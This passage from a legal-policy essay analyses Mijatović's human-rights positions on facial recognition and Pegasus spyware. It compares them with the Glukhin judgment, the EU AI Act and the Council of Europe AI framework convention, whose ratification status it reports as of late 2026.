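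The Strasbourg Court decided *Glukhin v. Russia* in July 2023, two months after the follow-up. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. The police found pictures of the journey on social media and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition to find him, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The judges accepted that they had, partly because there was no other explanation for how quickly the police had identified him and the government did not expressly deny it. This eased the problem of proof that Mijatović had raised in Helsinki.

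The Court found violations of both private life and freedom of expression. It considered facial recognition highly intrusive, especially when used live, and saw no pressing need for it against a peaceful protester suspected of a minor offence. It required states that use the technology to have detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, but did not prohibit it. This position is much closer to Mijatović's in 2019 than to the UN office's.

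Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A member state must first pass a law allowing these uses, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each deployment in advance. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which is how the police seem to have first identified Glukhin. The Act's special safeguards for those searches are among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed until December 2027.

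The Act restricts predictive policing by prohibiting forecasts that a particular person will offend if those forecasts rest solely on profiling or personality traits. This goes further than Mijatović did, because no one has to show a discriminatory result first. However, the ban does not cover software that forecasts crime by district, and the Act does not require the independent discrimination audit she wanted.

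The United Kingdom has no comparable list of prohibitions. Police in England and Wales rely on their general powers, data protection, equality and human rights law, and national guidance written largely in response to the Bridges case. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition, more than six years after Mijatović asked states to legislate.

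### The case against Pegasus

Pegasus is phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything, and then gives the operator access to everything on the device, its microphone and camera, and the owner's cloud accounts. In 2021 a group of journalists reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers of potential targets, including human rights defenders, opposition leaders and other journalists.

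As Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, Mijatović responded on 27 January 2023 with *Highly intrusive spyware threatens the essence of human rights*. In it, she applied the Convention's tests in turn.

To meet the requirement of legality, the law must define the offences and people that surveillance may cover, limit its duration and provide for independent supervision. Mijatović doubted that any law could do this for Pegasus. She argued that the spyware reaches everyone around the target and that nobody can confine it to one person or period, so a judge who approves its use cannot know what it will collect. Victims can rarely detect or prove an infection, which leaves them without an effective remedy. She concluded that it was "virtually unimaginable" that such spyware could ever meet the legal requirements.

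Mijatović's argument on legitimate aim depends more on the facts. National security is a legitimate aim, but she saw little evidence that spyware had prevented crimes and many signs that it was used for political purposes, often without a court order. Governments had also obstructed inquiries. This is strong evidence of abuse, but it cannot prove that every use of spyware has an illegitimate aim.

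The last test is whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. Mijatović wrote that the Strasbourg Court allows secret surveillance devices only when a threat is aggravated and ordinary methods have failed in the specific case. Given how much Pegasus reveals about the target and an unknown number of other people, she found it "difficult to imagine" a proportionate use.

Governments have a serious case for keeping spyware such as Pegasus. Terrorists and organised criminals use encrypted messaging, so a wiretap reveals little of what they say. Hacking a phone gets around the encryption without the general "backdoors" that Mijatović had opposed at the OSCE, which would weaken security for everyone. She accepted that states must protect their people and that sophisticated surveillance may sometimes be necessary, but she objected that governments had shared too little about the dangers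 Pegasus was supposed to avert. Intelligence services cannot publish all their successes, so the lack of public information is weaker evidence than she implied. They could still show the evidence to a court or a parliamentary committee in private.

German law is a more direct challenge to her argument on legality. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may secretly search a computer if there is concrete evidence of a danger to an exceptionally important interest, such as human life, and in principle only with a judge's prior approval. On that view, hacking can be lawful if the law and the software both restrict what investigators may collect. Mijatović would presumably reply that no outsider can verify those restrictions once the software is on a phone. That depends on how the particular tool is built and what records it keeps, which she does not examine in her comment.

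Mijatović asked Council of Europe states for a strict moratorium on the export, sale, transfer and use of spyware such as Pegasus, and for a precise legal framework with judicial review, parliamentary scrutiny and redress for victims. Four months later, in the follow-up on AI, she cited Pegasus as an example of how slowly states respond to risks from technology, particularly when powerful companies develop it. Pegasus is not an AI system, so the example is indirect evidence about AI.

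Council of Europe states have not adopted the moratorium. In April 2025 a group of governments led by France and the United Kingdom backed a voluntary code of practice for commercial hacking tools, based on the assumption that states will keep using them. The EU's Media Freedom Act has restricted the use of spyware against journalists since August 2025, but still allows it in investigations of serious crime, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. In June 2025 an Italian parliamentary committee confirmed that the intelligence services had used Graphite, a rival product from Paragon, against activists who rescue migrants at sea. The committee considered the surveillance lawful because the services had obtained the authorisations that Italian law requires, though on Mijatović's reasoning authorisation alone would not have been enough.

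### Regulation or a moratorium

Mijatović never explained why she wanted regulation for facial recognition but a moratorium for spyware. The most plausible reason in her texts is that she thought the law could limit facial recognition but not spyware. A statute can specify where police may place a camera, whose faces go on the watchlist and how soon police must delete images of everyone else, and an inspector can check all of this. She believed no such limits would be effective for Pegasus spyware. Her 2019 rule against systems whose risks nobody can reduce supports this reading.

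Timing probably mattered too. Mijatović wrote about facial recognition in 2019, before the Bridges and Glukhin judgments, and about Pegasus after journalists and official inquiries had documented widespread abuse.

The distinction between live facial recognition and spyware is weaker than it looks, because live facial recognition also affects everyone near the target, often without their knowledge. Those were two of her reasons for thinking spyware could not be controlled, and the UN office wanted a moratorium on facial recognition in public. Her position on spyware also leaves open whether states could one day use it lawfully, since she asked for a moratorium and a new legal framework. If she thought no law could ever make Pegasus acceptable, she should have asked for a permanent ban.

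## What Mijatović asked of the AI treaty and what states adopted

The Council of Europe was negotiating a new treaty on AI while Mijatović was urging states to apply existing human-rights law. Late in the negotiations, she set out what the treaty should contain. The version that ministers adopted in May 2024 does not fully meet any of her demands, though it partly meets some.

### How states wrote the treaty

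In May 2019, the month Mijatović published her ten steps, ministers from the member states agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. An expert committee reported in December 2020. One of its options was a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves each state considerable freedom in applying them. An ordinary convention imposes more concrete duties and gives rights to people and companies. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) writes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the committee considered the looser form because detailed rules for AI might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation.

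A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, drafted the treaty at ten plenary meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. The Council of Europe's member states and the EU negotiated with eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. According to the Council's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on the treaty, 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers.

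The observers could not attend the drafting group, which admitted only potential parties to the treaty. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Ævarsdóttir (2024) complained that this group settled some of the final compromises very late, particularly on the treaty's scope, which left the plenary no time for meaningful debate. The group met in confidence, and Stoyanova found that the public documents from the plenary meetings do not show the positions of individual states.

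The committee finished its work on 14 March 2024. Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May, after Mijatović had left office, and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

### Mijatović's demands

Mijatović made her demands in an undated statement published by the Council of Europe. It probably dates from between May 2023 and mid-March 2024, because the page links to her May 2023 follow-up and she wrote that the negotiations were reaching their final stage. She wanted "unambiguous obligations" for states and named four things the treaty should contain. In the 2023 follow-up, she had also called for independent supervisors with the power to suspend AI systems. She has made no known comment on the adopted text.

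| What Mijatović asked for | What the treaty contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A legal framework that protects people from violations by public and private actors | Full duties for public authorities, but each state chooses how to deal with private actors (Article 3) | Partly met |
| Exemptions only if lawful, necessary and proportionate | Exemptions for national security and defence without a test of whether the exemption is necessary (Article 3) | Not met |
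| Clear criteria for identifying and banning unacceptable risks | Each state decides which uses are incompatible with human rights and whether to ban them (Article 16) | Not met |
| An effective remedy, including human review of automated decisions | Remedies and information for people affected, but no mention of human review (Articles 14 and 15) | Partly met |
| Independent supervisors who can suspend systems | Independent oversight with "necessary powers", which the treaty does not list (Article 26) | Partly met |

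### Private companies

Under Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe (2024)), states must apply all its duties to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later.

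A company that scores benefit claimants under contract to a welfare office therefore falls under the full set of duties. When the same company uses similar software to screen its own job applicants, those duties apply only if the state has chosen the first option. The second option can require little, because the *Explanatory Report* accepts administrative and even voluntary measures. Mijatović had asked for a "legal and regulatory framework", which a voluntary industry code does not provide.

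The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists three declarations in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead, without specifying them. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, so companies in the EU will not face a separate set of treaty rules. This gives the EU's promise a firm legal basis, although many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

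The Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee, for which Ævarsdóttir wrote the report, called the two-track system "a significant loophole". It said the system contradicted the Commissioner for Human Rights' position and states' positive obligations, and it wanted all member states to choose the first option. The EDPS (2024), the EU's data protection supervisor, had warned during the final week of negotiations against limiting the treaty to public authorities. States avoided that, since every party must do something about private companies.

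The two-track system is also closer to Mijatović's own work than the committee suggested. In her 2019 recommendation, she too asked less of companies than of states, but she wanted due diligence to be compulsory. Under the treaty, a state can leave even due diligence voluntary for companies, as long as it respects its other international obligations.

### National security, defence and research

Mijatović asked states to limit exemptions to those that had a basis in law and were necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Under that standard, a state could have withheld details of an intelligence tool, for example, if disclosure would endanger an operation, but it would still have had to assess the tool and submit it to independent oversight.

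The treaty takes a broader approach, under which a state need not apply it to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities must still comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The *Explanatory Report* adds that activities that interfere with human rights must have a legal basis and, where the state's existing obligations require it, be necessary and proportionate.

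This test applies to the activity, not the exemption. If an intelligence service uses AI to choose people for surveillance, the European Convention on Human Rights still requires the surveillance to be necessary, but the state does not have to justify exempting the service from the AI treaty's duties to document the system, assess its risks and oversee its use. Those safeguards would help an outsider find out whether the surveillance was necessary. This gap is directly relevant to Mijatović's objections to Pegasus.

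The national security exemption does not extend to ordinary policing. According to the *Explanatory Report*, the treaty covers the investigation of crimes and threats to public security unless national security is at stake. Police who use facial recognition to find a robber are covered, but a security service that uses the same software to find a spy may not be. The report also describes "dual-use" systems as covered when authorities intend to use them for purposes other than national security.

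The treaty excludes defence entirely. The wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. This gives states a better legal reason for the defence exemption than for the breadth of the security one, but the defence exemption still has no test of necessity. The research exemption is narrower, covering systems that are not yet available for use unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could test a fraud-detection model on invented records without applying the treaty, but the treaty would apply to a trial that affected real claimants' payments.

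The legal affairs committee proposed replacing the security and defence exemptions with a single clause that would have let states restrict the treaty's application only where the AI activities were necessary to protect national security or defence. This was close to what Mijatović wanted, although the clause did not mention proportionality. The adopted text does not include the clause.

### Bans and the assessment of risk

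Mijatović wanted all the states that joined the treaty to use the same clear criteria for deciding which AI risks are unacceptable. Article 16 requires each state to consider a moratorium, a ban or another measure for uses that the state itself judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. One country could therefore ban live facial recognition in public places while another allowed it, and both could comply with the treaty.

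The EDPS was "deeply concerned" that the draft contained no red lines (uses of AI that the treaty itself would prohibit). It also found no clear criteria or examples to guide states. It noted that red lines had received very broad support in the expert committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty, and cited as a precedent the protocol to the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine that prohibits human cloning.

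Mijatović asked for criteria for bans rather than a list of them. States would have had to agree on a list, and some entries might have dated quickly or covered harmless uses. Criteria need not name any technology. The treaty could, for instance, have required a ban whenever a use threatened a serious violation that no safeguard could prevent, much like the rule in her 2019 impact assessment. The *Explanatory Report* comes close to this by advising states to check whether they can mitigate a risk before they ban a use, but it leaves the decision to each state.

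The rest of Article 16 is closer to Mijatović's first step. States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, taking account of the severity and probability of harm. They must document the risks. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights may be affected and require testing before first use. The treaty does not require outside review or publication of each assessment, though she considered both essential for public authorities.

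To help with these assessments, the Council of Europe published a method called HUDERIA in late 2024. Users first examine a system's context to decide how much scrutiny it needs. They then consult people it may affect, assess how serious and likely the possible harms are, and plan how to reduce them. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* (2024), both public bodies and companies can use the method. It is guidance, so an authority that ignores it does not break the treaty. The method resembles the procedure Mijatović recommended, but it does not include the duty she proposed to suspend or give up a system when nobody can make it safe.

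### Remedies and human review

Article 14 of the AI treaty requires "accessible and effective remedies" for human-rights violations that result from AI. The duty applies only as far as a state's international obligations already require remedies, and in a way consistent with its own legal system. The first condition changes little for Council of Europe members, because Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights already requires them to provide remedies. For states outside Europe, the duty depends on their other treaties.

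The more useful part of Article 14 requires states to ensure that any AI system that could significantly affect human rights is documented, and that authorised bodies receive the relevant information. States must also take measures to ensure that affected people have enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and that they can complain to a competent authority. These requirements address the problem of proof that Mijatović had raised in Helsinki.

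Each state interprets these conditions for itself, deciding what counts as a significant effect and when a system has substantially informed a decision. A government could argue that a fraud score did not substantially inform a decision because an employee read the file afterwards. The claimant might never hear about the score, since states need only pass information to affected people "where appropriate and applicable". Article 15 includes a separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but it concerns direct interaction, such as a conversation with a chatbot, and would not help a benefit claimant whose file a model had ranked. The legal affairs committee thought the treaty should have been clearer that governments must tell citizens when they use AI in reaching binding administrative decisions.

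Mijatović also asked for an explicit right to human review. Article 15 instead provides for "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" under existing law. Human review appears only in the *Explanatory Report*, as an example of what those guarantees should include when a system takes or substantially informs a decision that affects human rights. A court may use the report to interpret the treaty, but a right in the treaty itself would put a claimant in a stronger position. The legal affairs committee tried and failed to add a reference to human review to Article 15.

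### Supervision

Article 26 provides part of the oversight Mijatović wanted. Each state must have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A state can give this role to an existing body, such as a data protection authority or an ombudsman.

The treaty does not explicitly require the body to be able to inspect source code, hear complaints or suspend a system. One state could reasonably conclude that effective oversight requires such powers, while another could set up a body that only issues reports. The *Explanatory Report* also allows oversight functions inside government bodies, provided they are sufficiently distant from those they supervise. The legal affairs committee proposed adding investigative powers and the power to act on complaints, but not the power to suspend systems. States did not adopt the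 proposal.

Equality bodies and national human rights institutions had pressed for stronger supervision during the negotiations. *Safeguarding equality in Europe*, published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, summarises a joint statement that asked states to align supervisors' powers with those of existing bodies and to enable them to cooperate. Article 26 provides for cooperation "where practicable". The statement also proposed an international committee that would include national supervisors and take advice from experts in equality and human rights. States instead chose a Conference of the Parties made up of their own representatives.

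Each party must report to the treaty's Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can question how a state deals with private companies and recommend changes, but its recommendations are not binding. Parties must settle disputes about the treaty by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty creates no new court or procedure for individual complaints, so a person harmed by AI must rely on national remedies and, in Europe, on the Strasbourg Court.

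### The case for a flexible treaty

Defenders of the treaty can reasonably answer many of these criticisms by pointing out that governments from several continents, with different legal systems, had to agree on one text. The legal affairs committee accepted that this made general wording understandable, valued the treaty's potential global reach, and expected states to add more detailed instruments later. In the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Framework Convention* (2024), the Secretary General said that the text struck "the right regulatory balance" because governments, experts, industry and civil society had contributed to it.

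ECNL represented international non-governmental organisations in the negotiations but criticised the resulting treaty. In *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024), it compared the treaty to an empty eggshell and mocked the phrase "seek to ensure", which appears in the articles on democratic institutions, chatbots, harmful effects and public consultation. The phrase commits a state to trying, which makes failure to comply harder to prove.

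Stoyanova takes a position between the two camps. She reviewed the negotiating documents and found that states weakened protection during the talks, notably by covering private actors only indirectly. Yet she argues that a more abstract treaty does not necessarily impose weaker duties. The EU AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their category of risk. The treaty has no such categories, but it requires AI activities to be consistent with human-rights law. Its duties can therefore apply to a harmful system that nobody thought to list, and can become more demanding as courts develop the law.

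She also expects the treaty's principles to help with that development. The Strasbourg Court often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. A judge considering whether a state had protected someone from a discriminatory algorithm could use the AI treaty's provisions on transparency and risk assessment to decide what the state should have done. A binding judgment could then give a loosely worded article a more exact meaning.

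This argument is persuasive for Europe, but it depends on suitable cases and would take several years. It does not apply to the United States, Canada or Japan, which are outside the Strasbourg Court's jurisdiction. Meanwhile, officials and companies have to decide what the general wording requires of them, and the EDPS expected their answers to differ between countries.

According to the *Explanatory Report*, the treaty creates no new human rights and aims to help states meet their existing obligations. Article 21 protects those obligations, so no government can use the treaty to justify lowering its standards under the European Convention on Human Rights. Mijatović started from the same obligations but wanted detailed rules for carrying them out. Where the treaty leaves those details to each state, it adds little for countries that the European Convention already binds.

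### Where the treaty stands in December 2026

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, the EU's.

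The EU counts towards the five ratifications required but not towards the three required from Council of Europe member states. Of the other 20 signatories, 15 are Council of Europe members and five are from outside Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only four members are neither in the EU nor among the signatories: Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. The treaty therefore has broad formal support, but none of the five non-European states has ratified it. If they never do, the treaty will lack the wide membership that helped to justify its loose wording.

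Some commercial websites state that the treaty took effect in November 2025. One of them, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), names the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. The official record contradicts this, listing the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and not listing France separately from the EU.

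The treaty enters into force three months after the fifth ratification, on the first day of the following month. If four more signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, ratified by the end of December 2026, it would bind them and the EU by 1 April 2027.
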